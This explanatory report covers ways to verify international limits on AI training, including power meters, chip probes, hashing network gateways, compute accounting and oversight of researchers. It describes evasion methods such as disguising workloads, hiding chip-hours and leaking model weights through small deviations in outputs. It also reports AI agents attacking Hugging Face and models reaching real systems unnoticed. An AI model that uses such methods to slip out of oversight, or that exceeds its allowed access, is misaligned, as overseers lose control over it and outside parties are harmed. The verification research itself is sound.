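| Probe compared with declared work | 100% | All 188 hidden bursts | The same, plus witnessed recordings | One chip |
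| Figures reported by the chip | 99% | 43–87% | Software on every server | Nine types, up to eight chips at once |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because each experiment used different jobs and disguises. The probe is clearly better than the facility meter at catching short bursts. But one meter could cover a whole building, while a verifier using probes would need thousands of them for a large site and probably a permanent presence there.

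### Whose hardware to trust

An operator who controls the software can make a chip report false figures, such as those recorded the day before during honest inference, and no classifier can correct for this. Rahman and Tajdari say a verifier would need chips with a protected way of reading the figures, a signature on each reading to show that nobody has altered or replayed it, and a check that the monitoring program is genuine. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the protected reading paths and verified monitoring firmware do not exist yet.

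Cloud providers are in a better position because a customer who rents chips usually controls only its own programs, while the provider controls the machine underneath and can trust the figures. A provider could use this kind of classifier now to check whether a customer who has declared inference is really training. This wouldn't help against a company that owns its data centre, or a provider that is protecting a favoured customer.

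A separate meter or probe lets the verifier take readings without relying on the operator's chips, but the operator has to trust the verifier not to misuse them. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to work out the design and even the weights of AI models. A rival government's probe on every chip would be a serious espionage risk. Taking fewer readings might reduce the risk. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the data, but that is still about 39,000 readings a second, and they did not test what else those readings would reveal. A building meter that takes two readings a second should reveal far less.

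The chip probes also miss some of the current a chip draws. They clamp around the main power cables, but some current reaches the chip through the slot that connects it to the server.

### Recording what goes in and out

A different approach is to record the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway on every network connection between a cluster and the outside world. For each group of data packets, the gateway would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

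Later, the verifier can pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. If the operator hands over something different from what passed through the gateway, the hashes won't match. The verifier need not check everything. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record, whatever the total amount of traffic:

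1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96

The hashes fix which data crossed the boundary and when, so the operator cannot later change its account of the traffic, but they do not show what the computers did with the data. To check that, a secure facility that both sides accept would have to re-run some of the declared jobs and confirm that they turn the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs. A secret training run inside the building might never appear in the traffic, and the gateway's main purpose is to stop the operator from getting the finished model out.

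Cankaya and colleagues put a lot of effort into blocking hidden messages. An operator could smuggle out information in unused parts of a data packet or in the precise timing of packets, so the gateway overwrites the unused parts and sends everything on a fixed schedule. Some of the overwriting requires random numbers. Both sides contribute to these numbers, because either side could hide messages in numbers it chose alone.

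The design also does not require a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single method can assure anyone that a capable opponent hasn't tampered with a chip during its design or manufacture. Optical splitters, which only divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of the signals so that it can check the other's equipment.

The main leak that remains is in the AI model's own answers. Running the same model twice on the same question can give slightly different results, so a verifier has to accept small differences, and an operator could use them as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word). For a very busy site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be:

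200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

Leaking a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) from the data centre this way would take a little over two days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully occupied and that the operator controls every answer. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of the leakage, and some AI developers have already published software for this.

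The building also needs physical security, because otherwise an engineer could carry the model out on a disk, or a hidden radio link could bypass the gateway.

### How much of this exists

By late 2026, researchers had tested the chip probes and the classifier for on-chip figures on real hardware, but only on a small scale. Amodo Design, which hosts sensor-equipped AI chips for security researchers, supplied the H200s for both probe experiments. The largest machine Rahman and Tajdari used had eight chips, far fewer than a prohibited run would normally need.

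The facility meter has only been tested in simulation. Kimpson and colleagues want to measure real training on many chips, but say they currently lack the equipment. The network gateway has been designed and simulated in software. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, about 2,600 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues note that other engineers have built devices that do parts of the job at full speed, and expect that a small team could produce a demonstration in only a few months.

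Few people are doing this work. The Time magazine article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes them as a small group of engineers. Kimpson and Cankaya both did their research with MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, and Rahman works at MIRI. Cankaya and colleagues mention TamperSec, which is developing protective enclosures for AI hardware.

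The researchers who build the detectors have also devised nearly all the known ways to disguise a workload. This is normal for a young field, but detection rates will probably be lower than those published once well-funded opponents try to evade detection. Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson, and Rahman and Tajdari have released data or code that outsiders can use to attack their methods.

### Reinforcement learning

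Most of these experiments used ordinary training, in which a model learns from existing data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily to improve reasoning and programming. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take much more compute than adjusting the weights.

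None of the sensor experiments tested reinforcement learning directly. The closest evidence comes from experiments that hid training among inference on the same chip. Kimpson's monitor detected bursts of training lasting a few seconds. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, after several rounds of improvement, detected at least 87% of training mixed with up to 20 times as much inference. A chip-level sensor would therefore probably detect the weight updates in reinforcement learning if the same chips also generated the model's attempts at tasks. But a developer can generate the attempts on separate chips, which would appear to be doing ordinary inference.

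It is harder to judge whether the facility meter would detect reinforcement learning. Kimpson and colleagues found that their method still worked when training made up only a fifth of a site's load, as long as it ran continuously. In reinforcement learning, the one-second rhythm might appear only in short bursts between long periods of inference. The method averages over five minutes, so it could miss these bursts.

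Even a classifier that perfectly separates training from inference could undercount the compute used to develop a model. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run uses 10^25 FLOP, 80% of it to generate the model's attempts at tasks. The classifier would report 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training and 8 × 10^24 of inference. The EU AI Act counts compute that generates training data, so the whole run could reach its threshold even though the classifier labels only a fifth of it as training. To get the total right, the verifier would have to know which inference was used to improve the model and which served customers, and the two can look identical from outside.

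### What an alert leaves open

Sensors detect training by its pattern of computing, which can occur even when the model isn't learning. Kimpson ran a training program that discarded every update, so the model never changed, and his monitor flagged it exactly as it flagged real training. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, because it only checks whether the work matches the declaration.

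Sensors cannot detect the purpose of a training run either. A chatbot and a weather-prediction model would produce similar power readings if developers trained them in the same way. Sensors also cannot measure how capable the finished model is, so somebody has to test it.

Whether the training was allowed depends on the rules and on what the operator has declared. The draft treaty allows a monitored run that stops at 9 × 10^23 FLOP but prohibits one that continues past 10^24, and the two look the same until the first one stops. Live sensors are therefore most useful where the rule is simple, such as a ban on all large training runs in a particular building. But a meter that detected training at an OpenAI data centre during the partial pause in August would not have shown that the company had broken its commitment.

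## Reconstructing past computing from records

A verifier who arrives after a training run has ended can't take live sensor readings of it, but can still ask the operator to account for every chip's time. In this method, called compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and the verifier checks it. The operator must show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest this as a way to check that nobody is using a known data centre for a large training run. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things a verifier could check now or in the near future.

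### Balancing the account

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and the verifier wants to know what they did over 90 days.

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days) | 21.6 million |
| Serving customers | −12.4 million |
| Declared training run | −5.2 million |
| Smaller experiments | −2.1 million |
| Idle or under repair | −1.4 million |
| Unexplained | 0.5 million |

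The unexplained part is only 2.3% of the total. But at the speed assumed earlier, it could have supplied:

500,000 × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is nearly twice the draft treaty's limit. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the operator would have to get the remainder below about 280,000 chip-hours, or 1.3% of the total. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the verifier would hardly need the register, because such a run takes 28 million chip-hours, more than the whole site had.

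The verifier should subtract only the jobs it has checked. If it can confirm 90% of the customer service, the other 1.24 million chip-hours go back into the remainder, which more than triples. Idle time needs checking too, because the easiest way to hide a job is to record its chips as idle. A power meter helps, since idle chips draw much less power than busy ones.

An operator can also hide work inside a genuine entry. If it declares 5.2 million chip-hours for a training run that a well-tuned program would finish in 4.9 million, the 300,000 left over are enough for a forbidden run. So the verifier has to know how efficiently the declared job could have run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research institute RAND, lists this among the unsolved problems.

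Unexplained chip-hours add up over time and across sites. A developer can pause a run, save the weights and continue in the next quarter, so 200,000 unexplained chip-hours in spring and another 200,000 in summer are together enough for 10^24 FLOP. The verifier therefore needs a running total for each operator. For rented chips, the cloud provider can look for jobs that a customer has split up to stay below a threshold. Seferis and Fist think providers could probably detect such splitting (*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*).

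Both sides also have to agree on which computing counts towards a model's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for deciding this, which are meant to limit gaming without discouraging companies from managing risks. For example, if computing used for safety tests counted towards a threshold, a company just below it could stay there by testing less.

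### Shavit's scheme

So far, the register contains only the operator's own claims. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to test them, and Scher and Thiergart cite his proposal as a source for their own approach.

While a model is training, the chips occasionally calculate a fingerprint of the weights in their memory and store it. The fingerprint is a hash, like those the network gateway would record, so it identifies the weights without revealing them. The developer keeps a training record of the code, the data in the order the model received it, and copies of the weights saved during training. Later, the verifier reads the fingerprints from the chips and asks the developer for the record of the training that produced them.

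The verifier then re-runs parts of the recorded training. It loads one saved copy of the weights, trains it on the next stretch of data with the declared code, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the two match, that stretch of training could have happened as the developer described. If the developer had trained a forbidden model on those chips, the fingerprints from those chips would not match any weights that the declared training produces. If the developer refused to supply a record, the fingerprints would remain unexplained, like the half-million chip-hours in the example.

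This takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. If the developer saved the weights 1,000 times, re-running 20 of the stretches between saves takes about 2% of the original compute. If a tenth of the record were false, those 20 stretches would have an 88% chance of including at least one with a false record.

The scheme needs chips that take fingerprints and that their owners cannot tamper with. One option is to enclose each chip with a secure processor that could save snapshots of the chip's memory. The enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. As with the network gateway, the verifier also needs a data centre that both sides trust for the re-runs, which they call "a tall order".

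Baker and colleagues describe a version that works without fingerprints from the chips. The verifier re-runs samples of the declared work and uses power meters or similar sensors to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing at the site. But they warn that a developer might design code and data to pass a partial re-run, and nobody yet has reliable tests for this.

### How many records to check

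Let f be the share of records that would reveal the violation if the verifier looked at them. A single random record misses it with probability 1 − f, and n independent records all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records show the violation and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one that shows it is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. As with the gateway's hashes, the total number of records doesn't matter.

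| Share of records that show the violation | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed to find a violation is roughly three divided by the share of records that show it, so an operator who makes the violation ten times rarer in the records makes ten times as many checks necessary.

All this assumes that the verifier draws each record separately and at random. Suppose the forbidden work took place on one day out of 100, and the verifier picks three days at random and checks 100 records from each. It still checks 300 records, but it has only a 3% chance of picking the right day. Records from the same day tend to be similar, so these are closer to three samples than to 300.

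Job size matters as well. A register might have 10,000 entries, one of which is a training run that used half the site's compute. If every entry is equally likely to be drawn, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including that run. A verifier should instead draw chip-hours at random and look up the jobs they belong to, which gives each draw a 50% chance of selecting the training run.

A worse problem arises if the operator has altered the records, because the formula assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it checks. If the verifier recognises only half of them, the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. If the forgeries are perfect, the chance is zero however many records the verifier checks.

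To guard against later changes, the operator can send the verifier a hash of each record on the day it creates the record, and the verifier can choose which records to check after receiving the hashes. But an entry that was false from the start also has a valid hash, so the verifier can expose it only by comparing it with other evidence, such as a re-run or a power reading. Sampling also misses any computing the operator never logged, so it is useful only together with a full account of the chip-hours.

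### Why a re-run gives different numbers

Even an honest developer's job may not produce the same numbers twice, because chips round their results and the order of the sums affects the rounding. A chip that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add billions of numbers, and the order can change with the type of chip or the number of requests the chip is handling at once.

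Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow, which is a good reason to re-run short stretches from saved copies. In inference, a tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Fixing the order of the sums makes the computation exactly repeatable. Software that does this exists for inference, but a verifier who can't require its use has to tolerate small mismatches.

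An operator probably could not hide an undeclared model's answers among the normal mismatches between a server's answers and a re-run. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the normal mismatch in current prototypes at 1% and concludes that an undeclared model could produce 1% of a server's answers without raising suspicion. A reply to the post disputes this and seems right, because the 1% applies to individual tokens. In an honest answer of 1,000 tokens, about ten would differ from the re-run, whereas an answer from another model would differ in far more places, so a verifier who compares whole answers could easily tell them apart.

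A more careful operator might change only the few tokens most useful to it. To detect this, the verifier can measure how unlikely the declared model was to produce each mismatched token. Rounding usually changes a token only when two candidates were almost equally likely, so a token that the model would hardly ever have chosen is suspicious. This check limits the operator to small deviations, but these can still carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimated such a leak at 0.1 bits per token.

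Cryptography might eventually replace much of the re-running. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* proposes that the developer's system produce mathematical proofs during the run. One proof would cover the starting point and others the training steps, while further checks would enforce the rules as training proceeds. The proofs would be "zero knowledge", meaning that they would reveal nothing about the data or the weights except that the claim is true. The paper estimates that a usable proof of concept would take about 36 months and slow training by less than 10%, but it also lists 13 open problems, so the estimate may be optimistic.

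### Compute disclosures

Two proposals from November 2026 would apply compute accounting to whole AI companies. Both come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants AI companies to slow down, or "pace", the development of more capable models. The group's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, had already suggested rules on how companies allocate their compute.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Auditors would have to verify that the compute they can see was used as claimed, and that the company has no compute they can't see. Lifland argues that nearly every kind of slowdown depends on this verification, because a company can use unmonitored computers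 to break almost any rule. Even a rule delaying a company's internal use of a new model would require checking that the model wasn't running on any of its machines.

Lifland also thinks that limiting large training runs is not enough. Researchers could keep improving their methods through small experiments, then apply all the improvements at once in the next large run. An auditor who looks only for large runs would miss those experiments, but a full account of the company's compute should include them.

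In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job, with the type of chip, the time and the chip-hours. For a research job, the log would also name the person responsible, the code, the datasets, any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it started. For inference, it would record the customer's or employee's access key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was later used for training. The company would also keep the text of each conversation, unless the customer's contract forbids it.

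AI systems and people would then sort the jobs. Anything that helps make models more capable would count as "capabilities" work, even if it also improves safety. That would include experiments, data preparation, training, and any internal inference that supports them. The rule largely solves the problem that reinforcement learning poses for sensors, because a model's practice attempts would count as capabilities work even though they look like inference. But Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases will be unclear.

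Their example shows the disclosure of an imaginary company before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that adds little to capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would publish these figures perhaps every two weeks, along with the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had classed as adding little to capabilities, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If misclassified projects use 10% of the compute in that class, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If they use only 1%, the chance is 26%. Repeating the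 draw every two weeks would help, provided the descriptions were detailed enough for a reader to notice the mistake.

### Why the basic audit is too weak

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a real slowdown. A company that reports its compute for transparency has little reason to cheat. But if the reported figures determine how much research it may do, the company gains from every chip-hour of research it can report under another category.

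The paper lists seven kinds of attack. The two it treats as most concerning for companies that appear honest require no outright lie. A company could do research on computers that its accounts don't cover, for example by using another company's models, or its staff could classify capabilities research as something else. A team that has used up its allowance will be tempted to describe its next experiment as safety work, and may partly believe it. Other attacks include executives deceiving the auditor and employees hiding work from executives.

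Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. That 6% has to cover both of the things Lifland wants an auditor to check. If a company hid 2% of its compute and misclassified 4%, for instance, the total would already reach 6%. The figure is a projection for a system that does not exist yet, so it deserves much less confidence than a measured error rate. On their blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly because of the urgency and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

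An error of 6% seems tolerable for a slowdown but would make the reconstruction useless for a ban. Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15% on capabilities work. If the error means 6% of all the company's compute, the true share could be 21%, which is 40% more research than the cap allows but still far below the 66% in the example. Under a ban, if a company had a million H100s, 6% would be 60,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days and one of 10^24 in less than five hours.

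*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another LessWrong post, similarly argues that totals, such as a model's total training compute or the share of compute that went to training, reveal little about whether the developer followed more specific rules. The post concludes that a verifier needs tamper-resistant records of individual jobs. Dean and Larsen's logs would record individual jobs, so the two approaches could work together if the company sent the auditor a hash of each log entry when it made the entry.

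In the meantime, Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and later move to financial disclosures. A chief executive who could be liable for a wrong figure would have a strong reason to check it.

### What a finished model reveals

If the records are missing, an investigator may still have the model. Its weights give part of the information needed to estimate its training compute. For each token, a typical model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and training takes three times as much calculation as inference. So:

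training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

An inspector can count the weights in the file, though if a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those count toward training compute. But the file doesn't include the number of training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion weights takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP with 15 trillion tokens and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP with 2 trillion. Only the first run would break the draft treaty. The model's test scores narrow the range only roughly, as in the earlier case of the company with 100 chips.

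A model's answers about past events are better evidence that it was trained after a given date than before it. If it can reliably describe an event from March without looking it up, somebody trained it on data from March or later. If it can't describe any events after March, the developer may have left out newer data. A correct description also dates only the latest training, because the developer may have done most of the work a year earlier and added recent news in a short update.

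An inspector with the weights of two models can often tell whether one came from the other, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. This would help the inspector check the "earlier job" entries in a job log. Distillation is harder to detect this way because the new model has its own weights.

A model may carry signs of the chips that trained it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese companies show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These companies can obtain such chips only by renting or smuggling them. Even if DePue is right, his analysis would not show whether they rented or smuggled the chips, which is the important question for a regulator. Before relying on a method like this, a verifier should test it on many models whose hardware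 is already known and count the mistakes.

Inferences from a finished model are therefore most useful for deciding whose records to demand. They can also be evidence against a developer's false account, for example if the developer claims to have deleted a project in January but the model contains information about events in June.

### What to keep, and for how long

Connecting an event with its cause can take days. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, according to its technical report. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. A log like this can show what an intruder did and when, but linking the intruder to a particular model usually takes records from the company that ran the model.

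A week is quick, but the attack had a victim who noticed it. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that OpenAI's models had already been misbehaving on the company's servers for two months, and that the company was unaware of it for most of that time. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs that summer and found three in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed, and without Anthropic's records they might never have found out. Prohibited training normally has no victim, and investigators may take years to suspect it.

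Job logs should be kept long enough to cover the training run, the wait before release and any investigation. A run on a large cluster might take three months, and the developer might wait a year before releasing the model. An investigation can then take two years or more, as the Megaspeed case shows. The total is a little over three years, slightly longer than data is now kept in the stock market's audit trail. But a run of 10^24 FLOP on 16 chips takes two years alone, so a rule with a limit that low would require keeping logs for about five years.

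Keeping everything for that long would be impractical. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the operator has to store all the data behind the gateway's hashes for as long as the agreement requires. They estimate that a chatbot's answers leave the building with about 200 bytes of packaging for each token. At the very busy site in their example, which produces 400 million tokens a second, that would be:

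400 million × 200 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^15 bytes, or 7,000 terabytes a day

Much of the packaging is repetitive and would compress well, but five years of conversations would still take an enormous amount of storage, and they would contain millions of people's private messages. The verifier doesn't need them for that long, because it can choose its random sample within a few weeks and let the operator delete the rest. The same approach works for the saved copies of a model in training, which are large and numerous.

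A reasonable schedule might look like this:

| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of job logs, saved weights and network traffic | Verifier and operator | As long as the rule is in force |
| Job log | Operator, and the cloud provider if the chips are rented | Five years |
| Power readings for the building | Verifier | Five years |
| Final weights and code of large training runs | Operator | Five years |
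| Training data and intermediate copies of the weights | Operator | Until the verifier has sampled the run |
| Actions of AI agents, and the settings of each test | Operator or outside tester | At least a year |
| Customers' conversations | Operator | A few weeks, unless sampled |

The schedule should include the settings because a tester may discover months later that it configured a test wrongly, and then have to work out which other tests had the same fault. SC Media recommends recording which version ran, its configuration, who approved it and what changed.

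The retention periods are minimums, and once an alert comes in, the operator should stop deleting anything connected with it. The records will also have gaps, because some business customers pay for a service that stores none of their text. Their logs would contain only token counts and times, so the verifier could check how much computing the operator claims but could not re-run the job.

A rule requiring operators to keep records also needs a penalty for losing them. Otherwise, a guilty operator's best option is to delete everything. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear inspections, where a refusal to cooperate can itself suggest a violation, and note that an AI agreement could make such a refusal a violation in its own right. An operator with a month missing from its log would then be held responsible for the gap, even if nobody could establish what its chips had been doing.

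## Monitoring research, and learning from insiders

Job logs and saved weights help an investigator reconstruct a large training run. They help much less with restricted research (research banned regardless of how much compute it uses), because a researcher can test a new idea on very few chips.

Imagine that she thinks she has found a cheaper way to train language models. She tries it on a small model with 100 million weights and 2 billion tokens of text. By the earlier formula for training compute, this takes:

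6 × 10^8 × (2 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

One H100 can do that in about 20 minutes. The draft treaty's lowest threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is more than 8,000 times larger, so she would not have to tell anyone about the test.

Some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so she would eventually need bigger tests. But she could still do a lot of research under a limit on compute. Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, studied 36 improvements in training methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he estimated that developers could have made about half of them with no more than eight H100s.

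An outsider would also struggle to tell permitted from forbidden research, because the same people do both with the same code. For example, a hospital's engineers might find a way to train a scan-reading model on less data, and their method might work just as well for a general-purpose model.

### What the draft treaty would restrict

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This includes research on better ways to train general-purpose models and on ways to train them outside monitored buildings. It also includes the design and manufacture of better AI chips, partly because efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

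A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. States would have to monitor "controlled" research and open it to review. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish "banned" research, although US free-speech law may prevent some of these restrictions. The division could move the boundary as the field changed.

One precedent is American law on nuclear weapons, which since 1946 has treated information about their design as secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. But few private citizens had a use for that information, whereas the methods behind today's AI are already common knowledge in the industry.

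To check compliance, each state would set up an agency that stays in touch with researchers whose work is close to restricted topics and gives them a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on those topics and keep track of where they work now. They would also place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

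Interviewers could question several members of a project separately and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues think conspirators may find it hard to lie convincingly, but say it is unclear how well the method works. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. The draft treaty lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. If that state ordered the violation, the researcher is unlikely to admit it in front of one of its officials.

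Inspectors could also detect forbidden research by checking monitored training runs for unfamiliar methods. This could catch a company that wants to use a forbidden discovery in an ordinary product, but a secret project would have no reason to use its best method at an inspected site.

### How many people matter

Scher and colleagues think a research ban is checkable because few people have the skills to break it, "likely only thousands or tens of thousands". They give several estimates:

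| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of Amazon's AGI lab would trust with the budget for a frontier model | Under 150 |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions, perhaps tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is partly a guess. The papers on six leading models list 2,708 contributors, and Scher and colleagues roughly doubled that number to cover companies that publish no such lists. The result is a reasonable estimate of how many people build frontier models with current methods. Intelligence services could track a good share of them.

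It is less convincing for research that needs few people. Eight researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. All of them worked at Google or had recently left, so a watch list of AI companies would probably have covered them, but one was an intern. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

AI systems now do some of the work too, which could reduce the number of people in a position to report a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to GPT-4, of whom 85 were "core" contributors. If each person had an independent 1% chance per year of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^n for a project of n people:

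| People who know | Chance of a report within a year |
|---|---|
| 287 | 94% |
| 85 | 57% |
| 10 | 10% |

The 1% figure is invented, and the chances would not be independent. A government would choose loyal people and watch them, so all three results are probably too high for a state project. But the results still show how much protection a verifier would lose if ten people with AI agents could replace a team of 287.

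Those agents might not need many chips. At the 2,000 tokens per second per chip assumed earlier for a busy site, a cluster of 16 chips, which would be exempt from registration, could run 320 agents that each produce 100 tokens per second. That is a high estimate, because the largest models run more slowly and the agents would also need chips for their experiments. Fist and colleagues describe AI as already superhuman at many aspects of software development, but they are unsure how much automated research would speed up progress.

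The estimate of tens of thousands therefore seems fair for 2025 but will become less useful as automation improves. A team that rents its agents from an AI company still leaves a record there, and the company could search its customers' requests for signs of restricted research. Companies already search this way for people trying to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how reliable the searches are. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI agents to refuse forbidden research and report it. A violator could remove that training, but doing so would involve at least one more person who might talk.

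### Signs of secret research

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague published their discovery that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov went to a university library in Voronezh to see whether anyone had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, the splitting of atoms. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a bomb project.

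Flerov had drawn the correct conclusion from the journals in a library. American physicists had begun holding back such papers in 1940, and by 1942 they were working on a bomb. His letter may have mattered less than the story suggests, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941.

It worked because the silence was abrupt. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, and there was no obvious innocent reason for all the best of them to stop at once. In AI, companies have already stopped publishing much of their work for commercial reasons. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training data in detail in 2020, but that companies now disclose very little about how they develop AI. Under the draft treaty, silence would be even weaker evidence of prohibited work, because everyone who obeyed the treaty would stop publishing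 banned research too.

A verifier could look at individual careers instead. In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 5,000 researchers at the top companies join a secret project and publish nothing for a year. Another 990, or 20% of the rest, also publish nothing because they have changed jobs or moved into management. Only 5% of these 1,040 people are in the project. If the verifier also knows who has taken a job with an employer that sells no product, and this applies to 30 of the 50 but only 5% of the 990, it can narrow the list to about 80 people, 38% of them in the project. That is few enough for investigators to check each one.

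Paying researchers can keep some of them out of such projects. In 1994, the United States and other countries set up a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work and kept them in contact with foreign colleagues. Scher and colleagues see it as a model for supporting AI researchers who would lose their jobs under a ban.

Unexplained efficiency is another sign. If a declared run of 10^23 FLOP produces a model as good as earlier ones that took 10^24, somebody may have improved the method tenfold, which would normally take the whole field about two years at the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier. Better data or distillation could also explain the result. Under the treaty, the technical body would test models from declared runs, so it would know what a given amount of compute usually achieves and could ask about exceptions.

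Verifiers would also want to know how much of a company's research is done by AI systems, because a sudden rise could mean much faster progress with the same staff. At present they would have to rely on the company for this information. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claims on this subject in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on evidence the public cannot see, including internal tests of research ability and a survey of how staff use the models.

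Two bills in Congress would give the government some of this information. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would require companies to report regularly and confidentially on the risks of models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up or automate AI research. These reports would complement the research compute disclosures that the AI Futures Project proposes, because a company whose AI improves can do more research with the same chips.

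### Supervisors inside banks

An inspector who works inside a company can ask what an experiment is for, which can't be learned from a meter. Banking regulators have placed staff inside banks for decades. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps staff permanently in big banks. British supervisors, however, mostly work from their own offices.

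Bank supervisors read a bank's internal reports, some of them daily, and can demand other documents, attend meetings and question staff. Rules against discussing business on private phones or email help ensure that supervisors have records to demand. The nuclear industry has a similar system, with two resident inspectors at each American power plant. Supervising AI developers this way would be expensive, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the cost should be manageable.

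Resident supervisors can still miss a lot. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades by its London office, while the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trading portfolio out of some of its regular reports, and that the OCC had not asked for the missing data. An AI company could leave a research project out of its reports in the same way.

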